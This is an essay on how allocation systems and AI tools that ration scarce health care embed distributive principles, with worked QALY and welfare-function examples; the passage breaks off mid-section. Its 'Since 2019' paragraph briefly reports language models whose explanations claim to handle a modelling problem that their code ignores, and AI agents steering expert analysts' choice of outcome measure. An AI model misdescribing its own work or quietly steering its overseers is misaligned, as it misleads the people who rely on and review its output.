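# Choosing a distributive principle for AI systems that ration scarce goods

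## How a value judgement gets into an allocation system

Hospitals, insurers and public agencies regularly have less of something than people need, such as donor livers, or intensive-care beds in a bad epidemic. An allocation system is the score, model or procedure that ranks people for the scarce good or selects who receives it. Such systems are old, but software now does much of the ranking and selecting. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 US states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes such as detecting fraud and deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance.

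Any system that rations scarce goods applies a distributive principle, a rule for comparing distributions of benefits and burdens among people, even if its designers never wrote one down. Philosophers and economists mostly argue about four families of principle. Utilitarians choose the outcome with the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians think it matters in itself how people's outcomes or chances compare. Sufficientarians think it matters most that people have enough. Most of these principles favour a young patient who is gravely ill and would recover completely. They disagree about patients who are badly off but would gain little, or who have already had a long life and would gain a lot.

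### From a pool of candidates to a ranking

Stripped of clinical detail, an allocation system does six things in order:

1. It defines the pool: who counts as a candidate at all.
2. It predicts an outcome for each candidate, ideally both with the good and without it.
3. It converts the prediction into a currency, the unit in which it counts benefit, such as lives or years of life.
4. It combines the values, with or without weights, so that each candidate or each possible allocation has one number.
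5. It ranks by that number until the supply runs out.
6. It breaks ties.

Prediction is the factual step. A model can forecast whether patients with certain blood results will be alive in five years, and statisticians can later check those forecasts against what happened. Ranking is just sorting. The other steps involve moral judgement, either alone or mixed with fact.

Deciding who belongs in the pool, for instance, is only partly a clinical matter. Doctors can say who is too ill to survive an operation, but their training does not tell them whether a hospital should consider people from another region, or people whose insurance has lapsed. The choice of currency is also a moral one, because a system that counts lives treats a rescue that adds six months of life the same as one that adds forty years. Designers are most likely to overlook the judgement they make in weighting. A system that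 adds up years without weights gives every year a weight of one, and that choice needs a defence like any other. The rule for breaking ties also matters more than it seems to, because forecasts are rough. Predictions of 14.1 and 13.9 years are effectively tied, and a lottery, a waiting list and a preference for the younger patient could each settle the tie differently.

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, writes the core of this as an optimisation problem. Let u(i, j) be the extra health that patient i can expect from resource j, compared with not getting it. Let π(i, j) be 1 if the patient gets the resource and 0 if not, and let C(j) be the number of units available. The system then chooses the π's to

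maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ π(i, j) × E[u(i, j)], subject to Σᵢ π(i, j) ≤ C(j) for every resource j.

Ferzana tested the idea on 500 simulated emergency patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. Predictions were equally accurate in every policy that used them. One policy served patients whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold. Another served those whose risk the resource would reduce most, weighted by the severity of their condition, and it produced 18–25% more total benefit. So the same predictions can support quite different allocations. The size of the advantage is less informative, because the second policy optimized nearly the same quantity that Ferzana used to score all the policies. The weight that quantity gave to severity and its penalty for leaving severe cases untreated were moral choices.

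### Scores, trained models and language models

Systems differ in how easily an outsider can find these choices. A fixed score is a short published formula. Harvard Medical School's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* gives the example of MELD-Na, which estimates the three-month mortality of patients with cirrhosis and is used to put the sickest first in line for a liver. Anyone with the test results can recompute the score and see which results raise a patient's priority. The article contrasts this ranking with kidney allocation, which favours those who have waited longest, and with emergency departments, which treat urgent cases first and everybody else in order of arrival.

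A trained prediction model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past records to estimate a target variable, the outcome its developers chose. It may use many inputs. The United Kingdom's older liver score used a few blood markers, while the present one uses 28 variables from donor and recipient, according to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The moral choices can still be found in the target variable and in the rule that turns predictions into ranks, but this requires documents and some statistics.

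When a doctor asks a large language model for advice, it generates text without anyone having set a target variable, a currency or a table of weights for that question. Its answer may include reasons, but they don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at the ranking.

### Counting benefit in QALYs

The most common measure in health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), combines length of life with its quality. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it as time alive, scaled to reflect how people value different states of health. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Most other states fall in between, though a few have negative weights because people rate them as worse than being dead. A person's total is the number of years in each state multiplied by that state's weight,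 summed over the states. The benefit of a treatment is the total with it minus the total without it.

Suppose a patient would live 4 more years at a weight of 0.5 without an operation, and 10 more years at a weight of 0.8 with it. The operation gains

(10 × 0.8) − (4 × 0.5) = 8 − 2 = 6 QALYs.

The 6 looks like a measurement, but it combines forecasts of years, which can prove right or wrong, with weights that depend on people's valuations of health. Researchers get the weights by asking people to trade length of life against health, or by giving patients a questionnaire and scoring the answers with values from a survey of the general public. Turner and colleagues report that specialists still dispute whose valuations should count, since people who live with a condition often adapt to it and outsiders tend not to allow for this. Critics also object that the weights disadvantage disabled people.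 When QALYs are added up, the usual practice is to treat each one as equal, regardless of who gains it, which economists summarise as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". Turner and colleagues list this among the framework's assumptions and note that others have challenged it on grounds of both equity and efficiency.

Changing the measure of health can change who appears to be worse off. Turner and colleagues cite figures for England in which life expectancy at birth is 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women, a difference of more than three and a half years. In quality-adjusted years, the figures are 68.21 for men and 68.24 for women. Someone who thinks shorter-lived groups have a stronger claim on health care would see a disadvantage for men in life expectancy but almost none in quality-adjusted years.

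### The social welfare function

Once each person's benefit has a number, the system still has to combine the numbers. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's well-being into a single figure and ranks outcomes by it. A general form is

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ) = Σ g(uᵢ),

where uᵢ is the well-being of person i, the sum runs over everyone in the pool, and g is a function, the same for all, that rises as u rises.

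The shape of g determines which distributive principle the system follows. Suppose a patient has had b QALYs so far, will die now without treatment, and would gain q QALYs with it. If u is a person's lifetime total of QALYs, treating this patient raises W by g(b + q) − g(b). When g is a straight line such as g(u) = u, the b cancels and only the gain q matters. When g flattens out as u rises, the same gain adds more to W if it goes to someone who has had fewer QALYs. With the square root as g, for example, a gain of 9 QALYs adds 1 to W when it takes a person from 16 to 25, but only about 0.58 when it takes a person from 55 to 64.

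Patient data cannot settle which g is right or what u should measure. It could be health over a whole life, health from now on, or something broader than health. A designer who counts only the future has in effect set b to zero for everybody. The formula also evaluates each person separately, so it cannot account for the gap between people, and anyone who thinks that the gap itself matters needs a different formula.

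### Cost in place of need

Developers of medical software make moral choices in ordinary design decisions, and few of them write down a social welfare function. In *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice*, Webb (2025) names four places to look for these choices: the target variable, the model's social and technical context, the input variables, and who is included in the training and validation datasets. Webb argues that writers on medical AI have discussed algorithmic fairness at length but paid too little attention to distributive justice.

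*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a target variable going wrong. The researchers had access, rare for outsiders, to a commercial algorithm's scores, inputs and objective, and to the patients' later outcomes. American health systems used the algorithm to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses more appointments and more attention from nurses. The hospital studied automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

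The score predicted each patient's medical cost in the coming year and did not use race as an input. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker at the same score, with 4.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile compared with 3.8 for White patients. The score understated Black patients' relative illness because, for the same number of chronic conditions, they generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues say the likely causes are barriers that keep poorer patients from care, and discrimination and distrust in dealings with doctors.

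To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the same data, identical except for the target variable. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Ordinary measures of accuracy revealed little of this difference, because each model predicted the other models' targets reasonably well.

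For most patients the score was only advisory, but doctors did little to correct its ranking. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of the score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

Obermeyer and colleagues allow that cost was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money, and it would have been close to the right one for an insurer with no other aim. It was wrong relative to the aim of helping people with complex health needs. The health systems also wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate, they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. If that is true, a designer does not have to choose between helping the worst off and producing the most benefit.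 The assumption fails where the sickest patients are also the hardest to help, and the designer then has to choose.

An accurate target variable can produce a similar pattern. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes a model that predicted length of hospital stay so that case managers could focus on patients with short predicted stays and free up beds faster. Patients from poorer areas tended to stay longer, so they would have received less of this help. The developers abandoned the model before using it. The disparity came from the goal of moving as many patients through the hospital as possible.

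### Context, inputs and data

The other places on Webb's list are easier to overlook. One is context, which *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) illustrates with NarxCare, an American program that was originally a law-enforcement tool for spotting the misuse of prescription drugs. It flagged people who visited several doctors and pharmacies, travelled far to do so or paid in cash. Doctors then began to consult it when deciding whether to prescribe pain medication. There, the same signals counted against patients who live far from specialists, need several of them or cannot afford insurance. The program was now being used to ration pain relief, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

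Heinrichs illustrates the choice of input variables with an older textbook case about kidneys. A policy in the United States sought the most QALYs per transplanted organ and therefore gave weight to tissue matching, which affects how long a transplant lasts. Most donors were White, so good matches were rarer for patients of colour, and those patients received fewer transplants. A reformed policy gave tissue matching less weight, which shifted organs towards these patients but somewhat reduced total QALYs. Neither policy used ethnic background as an input, but the weight given to tissue matching was enough to determine how total benefit was traded off against equal access.

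The choice of dataset determines whose history a model learns from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for predicting homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose target variable is the use of homelessness services. This outcome misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas and never use a shelter. Medical records have similar gaps. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points to under-diagnosis among people who receive substandard care or struggle to get any.

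A subtler problem is that past decisions affected the outcomes in the training records. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) call this decision dependency. Suppose a hospital wants to know a patient's risk without extra care. It needs to estimate E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the patient's outcome without extra care and X is what the hospital knows about the patient. A model trained on all past patients instead estimates E[Y | X], where Y is the recorded outcome under whatever care each patient received. Patients who did well because they received extra care look low-risk, so the system may deny that care to others like them. One remedy is to train only on patients who did not receive extra care. This works if, among patients with the same X, the choice of who got extra care was unrelated to how they would have fared without it, and if the records contain enough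 untreated patients of each kind.

### Since 2019

The manufacturer of the cost-based algorithm repeated the first analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try a target variable that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, and they planned to build improvements into a later version. Developers still try to predict cost. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025), for example, aims to forecast it more accurately and equitably for high-need patients.

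Other researchers have built tools to detect the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for comparing candidate target variables on a sample of only 1,024 patients. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic patient data released by the 2019 team to convert the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. They detected no average error across all patients, but the score predicted too little illness for about a third of the patient-years, among the sickest patients, and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Part of the harm therefore fell on very sick people of both races, and a prioritarian would object to that part even if the racial gap disappeared.

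In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination in health programmes, with a section on "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the definition covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software. Providers had until May 2025 to comply, but by then the department's enforcement plans had become unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In June 2026 HHS announced that a court had struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity and that the department would keep enforcing the protections for race, age and disability, among others. A ban on discrimination rules out some allocations, but hospitals must still decide whether to prioritise the sickest patients or those who would gain most.

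Language models have started to write prediction models. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for code to predict risk without intervention, using data in which past decisions had affected the outcomes. In the health-care task, with no hint in the prompt, none of the first six models tested accounted for this dependency, and the five newer ones did so in 2% of their responses. In 40% of the newer models' responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code didn't address it. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, success rose to 99–100% across the study. Human reviewers may not catch the remaining errors. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. A target variable, and the principle that comes with it,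 can thus enter a system without anyone deliberately choosing it.

### One treatment, four candidates

An invented case lets us compare the principles on the same facts. Four candidates will each die now without treatment, and there is only enough treatment for one. The forecasts are certain. Candidate C has had a disability since birth that gives each year a quality weight of 0.6, so C's 40 years so far count as 24 QALYs and 20 more would count as 12. The other three have always been in full health and would remain so if treated.

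| Candidate | Age | QALYs so far | Years gained with treatment | Quality weight | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 14 | 1.0 | 14 |
| C | 40 | 24 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| D | 62 | 62 | 9 | 1.0 | 9 |

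## The utilitarian view, which maximises total benefit

A utilitarian makes the function g in the social welfare formula a straight line, which leaves a plain sum:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = Σ uᵢ.

The four candidates have had 156 QALYs between them so far. Treating A would bring the total to 162, treating D to 165, C to 168 and B to 170. If u is lifetime QALYs, the utilitarian treats B, who would gain the most. B has already had more than twice as much healthy life as A or C, but that doesn't affect the choice.

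QALYs stand in here for well-being, which is what utilitarians ultimately care about and which includes more than health. In *Utilitarianism and the measurement and aggregation of quality*, Dolan asks how far QALY maximisation is utilitarian. Utilitarians also count effects on other people, so if D were a nurse who would return to work during an epidemic, the benefit to her patients could put her ahead of B. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, accept priority for key workers on these grounds. They doubt that utilitarians should go further and rank patients by social worth, because powerful people would abuse the ranking.

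### Lives, life-years and QALYs

Maximising benefit requires a way to measure it, and the choice of measure changes which of our four candidates the principle favours. Counting lives produces a four-way tie, since the treatment saves one person whoever gets it. Counting life-years favours C, who would live another 20 years. Counting QALYs favours B, because C's years have a lower quality weight. Whether that discount wrongs disabled people is a separate dispute.

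A hospital that only wants to save the most lives has to consider patients' chances of recovery, how long they need treatment and how many staff the treatment requires. Savulescu and colleagues use the example of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. If a hospital treats patients with a 90% chance of recovery instead of patients with a 10% chance, it saves nine people rather than one for every ten it treats. Time on the machine matters because a patient who needs a ventilator for four weeks may take the place of four patients who need it for a week each. Staffing matters because ECMO, a form of heart-lung bypass, might occupy three members of staff where a ventilator occupies one.

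Utilitarians care about how long people go on living and how well, so the number of lives saved is only a rough guide. Age matters only because it helps to predict both. Savulescu and colleagues propose a triage procedure that begins with the chance of survival and the expected time on a ventilator. If there are still too few ventilators, it adds a minimum length and quality of life, for example five years at normal quality. They prefer a cut-off to a full QALY calculation because doctors have to decide quickly and individual forecasts are uncertain. The drawback is that the procedure treats a patient with six years ahead the same as one with forty.

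The philosopher John Harris, a critic of QALYs for decades, thinks the number of years a treatment adds should not matter. He argues that everybody who faces death has an equal interest in going on living, and that a health service should meet that need before it spends money on improving other people's lives. *Understanding Harris' understanding of CEA* (Edlin, McCabe and colleagues, 2013), a defence of cost-effectiveness analysis, replies that doctors can only postpone death, and that it is hard to see why the length of the postponement should be irrelevant. If it were, an extra hour for a dying baby in pain would count for as much as seventy good years for another. A rule that puts life-saving first also has to specify how close death must be. Treatment that prevents a death five years from now saves a life too, and any time limit looks arbitrary.

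These replies are good objections to counting lives alone, but they are weaker support for the claim that benefit should rise in strict proportion to years, so that forty years count exactly twice as much as twenty.

### The case for the largest total

Utilitarians start from the premise that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Savulescu and colleagues note that this kind of equality was a radical idea in the nineteenth century, when large parts of the population had no political voice. In health care, it means that a year of healthy life for a stranger abroad counts as much as one for a government minister.

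The health economist Culyer argues in *Maximising the health of the whole community* that people need good health to flourish, and that health care often helps to produce it. If flourishing is what ultimately matters, the British National Health Service (NHS) has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to get as much health as it can from its budget.

A second argument asks what people would choose if they did not know whose place they would occupy. The economist John Harsanyi used such a veil of ignorance to defend maximising utility. Peter Singer and three colleagues applied the idea to QALYs in 1995, with an example in which Otto and Richard need the same donor heart. Otto would live 20 more years with it and Richard 38, all in full health. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, a set of teaching notes on the debate, supplies the arithmetic. Someone with an even chance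 of being either man can expect

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 38 = 19 years

if the heart always goes to the patient who would gain most. If a coin decides, the expectation falls to

0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 38 = 14.5 years.

Harris objected that only half the people behind the veil are eligible to survive under the first rule, whereas the coin toss makes everyone eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered in *Another peep behind the veil* that someone who is certain to be eligible for a 50% chance of survival still has only a 50% chance.

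That answer seems right, but the calculation also assumes that the chooser wants the highest average and doesn't mind risk. The veil makes people impartial, but they can still disagree about how much risk to take. A cautious person might give up some expected years to reduce the chance of a very short life. John Rawls, who made the veil famous, thought people behind it would secure the best possible worst outcome. His test doesn't settle the choice between Otto and Richard, because the worst outcome is death either way. But it favours kidney dialysis for a few people over hip replacements for many, since a bad hip is better than death. Edlin and colleagues add that Rawls never meant his version to distribute health.

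The argument from cost depends less on such assumptions. Williams (1988), in *Priority setting in public and private health care*, defined setting priorities as deciding "who is to get what at whose expense". When a budget is fixed, the expense falls on other patients. Edlin and colleagues imagine a hospital with £1,200 and five patients who would benefit equally from treatments costing £100, £100, £200, £500 and £1,000. The hospital can treat the first four. If it treats the fifth, it can afford at most two of the others, so two patients go without treatment for the sake of one. Marseille and Kahn (2019), in *Utilitarianism and the ethical foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis in resource allocation*, conclude that anyone who wants to depart from maximisation should calculate how much health would be lost. Savulescu and colleagues similarly want a society that rejects the utilitarian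 course to know what it is giving up, though they don't insist that societies follow it.

One can accept this demand without being a utilitarian, as most of the economists who argued hardest for measuring health did. Culyer sees no compelling argument that a unit of health has the same value whoever gets it, and wants a more equal distribution as well as a higher average. Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, notes that an agency with the task of reducing inequality must value extra years of life more when they go to people in worse health. The argument from cost is a strong reason to count the losses, but it takes a further argument to show that we should always choose the largest unweighted total.

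### Matching donor hearts to patients

*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of those losses. Surgeons cannot store a donor heart for long, so somebody has to choose a recipient without knowing which hearts will arrive next. American policy sorts patients by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, and puts those who have waited longest first within each tier. Officials are considering replacing it with a points score. The paper compares both systems with policies that aim directly to maximise life-years.

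In the study, the value of a match, U, is the patient's expected survival with this heart minus their expected survival on the waiting list. A greedy policy gives each heart to the compatible patient with the highest U, which can waste hearts. Suppose a type O heart arrives when one AB patient and one O patient are waiting, and the AB patient would gain slightly more. The greedy policy chooses the AB patient. If the next heart is type A, the O patient cannot use it and the hospital discards it, although the AB patient could have taken it. In the study's example, the greedy choice yields a total of 10, while giving the first heart to the O patient and the second to the AB patient yields 19.

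To avoid this, Zilberstein and colleagues rank patients by

Q = U − P,

where P, the "potential", estimates the future value lost by taking that patient off the list now. It is high for someone who is likely to get another good offer. The researchers first computed the best possible set of matches for a past period with full hindsight. They then trained a neural network to set P so that the patient chosen in hindsight would get the highest score. The network's 34 inputs include the patient's and donor's blood types, the patient's region and the make-up of the waiting list. Its training data came from the first three months of 2019, with the timing of events reshuffled to create extra examples. The test used the real sequence of patients and donors from the following nine months.

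| Policy | Basis of the ranking | Life-years gained per month |
|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | Urgency, blood type, distance, waiting time | 1,422 |
| Proposed points score | Weighted sum of patient characteristics | 2,354 |
| Greedy matching | Predicted life-years from this heart | 3,280 |
| Learned policy | Predicted life-years minus the potential | 3,302 |
| Perfect hindsight | Full knowledge of later events | 3,475 |

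The learned policy gained more than twice as many life-years as the current rules, but learning contributed little to the gain. Greedy matching, which ranks patients by the quantity the researchers wanted to maximise, achieved 1,858 of the 1,880 extra life-years a month. Much of the difference comes from a change of aim, because the current rules mainly try to prevent deaths among the sickest people on the list.

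The true gain is probably smaller, because the survival forecasts that guided the greedy and learned policies also determined the simulated outcomes. If the forecasts exaggerated a patient's benefit, that patient would look like a success. The simulation also assumed that transplant centres accept every heart they are offered, when in practice they decline some. Officials had not yet set weights for the points score, so the researchers had to learn them.

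Overall death and transplant rates differed little between the policies, but they varied considerably by blood type. Under every policy, AB patients had the highest transplant rate, while O patients had the lowest transplant rate and the highest risk of dying on the list. Part of the reason is that O patients are the largest group and can only take O hearts, which other patients can also use. The points score enlarged the AB patients' advantage and came with higher death rates for types A and B. The learned policies spread transplants more evenly among A, B and AB patients, but O patients still received them at a lower rate.

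Such a policy will reserve an O heart for an O patient when that raises the total, but it gives no weight to the fact that O patients have the worst chances. Zilberstein and colleagues do not claim that life-years are the right objective, and they note that their method would work equally well with extra weight for disadvantaged groups.

### Separate persons and the transmitter room

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is to the way it adds up benefits and harms across different people. A sensible person accepts an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the person who suffers also gets the benefit. Utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way. But when one patient dies so that others can be more comfortable, the patient who dies gets nothing in return. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism fails to take seriously that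 people are separate individuals with their own lives to lead.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the standard illustration. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to shut off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. Waiting will not make his injury worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. He tests a principle by asking whether any individual could reasonably reject it, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's. For a utilitarian, there must be some number of viewers whose combined disappointment outweighs his pain.

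QALYs have the same property. Suppose a cream for a mild rash is worth 0.01 QALYs to each user, or less than four days of full health. Then giving the cream to 1,401 people produces more benefit than saving B's life. In 1990, Oregon's first draft list of Medicaid treatments ranked some dental caps above surgery for appendicitis for much the same reason.

Savulescu and colleagues suggest that planners can avoid the problem by adding up only comparable goods, such as lives, or extensions of life of at least a year, which would exclude the cream. But they also say that adding up small harms can be a virtue, because the unemployment and depression that lockdowns cause should count against the deaths they prevent. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if small losses count when enough people suffer them, the cream's small benefits should count when enough people receive them.

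They also describe a case that may help the utilitarian more. It compares a hundred mild pains, each from one unit of some stimulus, with a single excruciating pain of the same duration from 75 units. A simple sum makes the mild pains worse, yet most people would rather have them, even if all hundred came in their own lives. The problem therefore arises even within a single life, where the separateness of persons is irrelevant. One explanation is that the scale is wrong and agony is far more than 75 times as bad as mild pain. With a better scale, Jones would outweigh many more viewers, though still not an unlimited number.

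Alastair Norcross defends the unlimited version in *Comparing Harms* (1997). People routinely accept a tiny risk of death for a small convenience, such as driving to a shop, and a society that sets speed limits above walking pace knows that some people will die so that others can save time. By the same reasoning, each of a billion football fans might happily accept a one-in-a-billion risk of being Jones. But Jones is already in the room, not facing a tiny risk of being there, and whether that changes what the rescuers owe him is a large part of the debate about known and statistical lives. Utilitarians can add that nobody can imagine a billion disappointments, so our confidence about the case may come from a failure of imagination. If so, that is a reason to doubt intuitions on both sides.

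### Limited aggregation

Refusing to add benefits at all is no better, because someone who only compares one person's loss with another's has trouble explaining why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one. John Taurek denied that the rescuer must save the five. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that adds some benefits and ignores others.

Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), imagines that a doctor can save either one person's life, or a second person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide the choice, because it is irrelevant next to a death. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) turns this idea into a general rule. Each person has a claim whose strength depends on how much they stand to gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if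 it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. The chooser adds up the relevant claims on each side and satisfies the side with the larger total. Voorhoeve tests relevance by considering what a person may refuse to sacrifice for a stranger. The loss of a leg is relevant to a death because a person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger's life, but a headache is not relevant because they would have to put up with one.

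This gives the answers most people want about Jones and the cream, but it runs into trouble with harms of intermediate strength. Suppose a death has a strength of 100, a moderate harm 10 and a small harm 1, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Preventing 11 moderate harms (110) then beats preventing one death (100), and preventing 111 small harms beats preventing the 11 moderate ones. But preventing the death beats preventing the 111 small harms, which are irrelevant to it, so every option loses to one of the others. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on what else is available. If a hospital can only choose between preventing the small harms and the moderate ones, it should prevent the small ones. If it could also save the life, the small harms become irrelevant and it should prevent the moderate ones, even though it won't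 save the life in either case.

Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) describes another awkward result. If preventing 111 small harms takes priority over preventing 11 moderate ones, then saving one life as well under each option should not change this, because the two lives are equal. But the small harms now compete with a death and become irrelevant, while the moderate harms still count, so preventing the moderate harms takes priority.

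None of this affects our four candidates, who all face death and have claims relevant to one another. The same is true of most organ allocation. Limited aggregation matters mainly when a health service divides a budget between grave and minor conditions, and an allocation system built for that task could not give each patient a fixed score. A patient's claim to pain relief might count in full one week and for nothing the next, because someone with a more serious illness now needs the same funds.

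## The prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to the worse off

Utilitarians would treat B, who would gain the most QALYs. Prioritarians also care about the size of the gain, but they think B's claim is weaker because B has already had a long and healthy life.

Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991) is the standard statement of the prioritarian view. It starts with Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is still more urgent to help the disabled child, though a large enough gain to the healthy child could outweigh this.

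Parfit noticed that two different ideas could support Nagel's judgement. One is that moving to the city would narrow the gap between the children. The other is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If the disabled child had no sibling, there would be no gap to narrow, but the child would be just as badly off, so on the second idea help would be just as urgent. Parfit compares this to the way people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

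Prioritarians look only at each person's absolute level of well-being. They see nothing good in making the better off worse off when nobody gains, so they avoid the usual complaint against egalitarians, which is that egalitarians see some good in it.

The view is easy to confuse with a utilitarian argument for sharing money. An extra £100 usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, so a utilitarian will often give it to the poor person. Prioritarians apply a similar discount to the benefits themselves, so that a benefit of a given size matters less the better off the recipient is. Parfit calls this "diminishing marginal moral importance". It requires units that measure equal benefits at every level, so that a rise from 9 to 10 is worth as much to a person as a rise from 99 to 100. An allocation system that gives extra weight to some QALYs relies on the same assumption. If a QALY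 does more good for people in poor health, part of the extra weight only corrects for the QALY's failure to measure that difference.

### From a principle to a formula

Parfit leaves it to judgement how much priority the worse off should get. The legal scholar Matthew Adler turned the idea into a method for evaluating policies in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). He ranks outcomes by the sum Σ g(u), where u is a person's lifetime well-being.

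Adler defends this formula with conditions that a good ranking should meet. The ranking should favour any change that helps someone and harms nobody, and it should not depend on which person occupies which position. Moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one should count as an improvement, provided the total stays the same and the transfer does not reverse their positions. Utilitarians reject this condition because they are indifferent between distributions with the same total. Adler also requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. This is Parfit's altitude point in formal terms, and many measures of inequality violate it. Together with a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps, these requirements lead to ranking outcomes by the sum of g(u), where g rises but gets steadily flatter.

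Many curves have that shape. The usual choice comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who introduced it in 1970 to measure income inequality:

g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or g(u) = ln u when γ = 1.

One attraction of this family is that its rankings stay the same whether we count well-being in months or years, but it needs a meaningful zero.

The inequality-aversion parameter γ sets how fast the curve flattens. A small gain to someone at level u gets a weight of u^(−γ). If one person has had half as many QALYs as another, a small gain to the first counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to the second. At γ = 0 the weights are equal and the formula is utilitarian. As γ grows without limit, the formula approaches leximin, which compares outcomes first by how the worst-off person fares.

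With γ = 0.5, g is proportional to the square root of u. The gains for our four candidates, using lifetime QALYs, are then:

- A: √26 − √20 ≈ 0.63
- B: √64 − √50 ≈ 0.93
- C: √36 − √24 ≈ 1.10
- D: √71 − √62 ≈ 0.55

So the treatment goes to C, who gains slightly fewer QALYs than B but starts from less than half as many. The next table shows how the choice changes with γ.

| γ | Weight of a small gain at 25 QALYs, relative to one at 50 | Candidate chosen |
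|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | C |
| 1 | 2.0 | C |
| 2 | 4.0 | C |
| 3 | 8.0 | A |

B wins if γ is below about 0.24, C wins from there to about 2.8, and A wins above that. D never wins, because B is worse off than D and would also gain more. C's range is wide partly because of the disability. It reduces the QALYs C would gain, but it also reduces the QALYs C has had so far, which raises C's priority.

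People who dislike choosing a number for γ may already make judgments that imply a range for it. Parfit illustrates Nagel's case with figures, though he warns that such precision is misleading. In the city, the healthy child is at 20 and the disabled child is at 10. In the suburb, they are at 25 and 9. Under the Atkinson formula, a parent's choice of the city on these figures implies a γ above about 1.9.

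When γ is 1 or more, however, g falls without limit as u approaches zero, so any gain to a newborn, who has had no QALYs yet, outweighs any gain to an older patient. A designer can avoid this by adding a constant to everyone's total, but the constant also affects every other comparison.

### Three meanings of "worse off"

The calculation above assumes that the worse-off patient is the one with the fewest QALYs over a whole life. Doctors more often mean the patient who is sickest now. Health economists often mean the patient whose illness will take away the most future health, and they measure this in two ways. If Qh is the number of QALYs that a person of the same age and sex could normally expect from now on, and Qc is the number that the patient can expect with existing care, then

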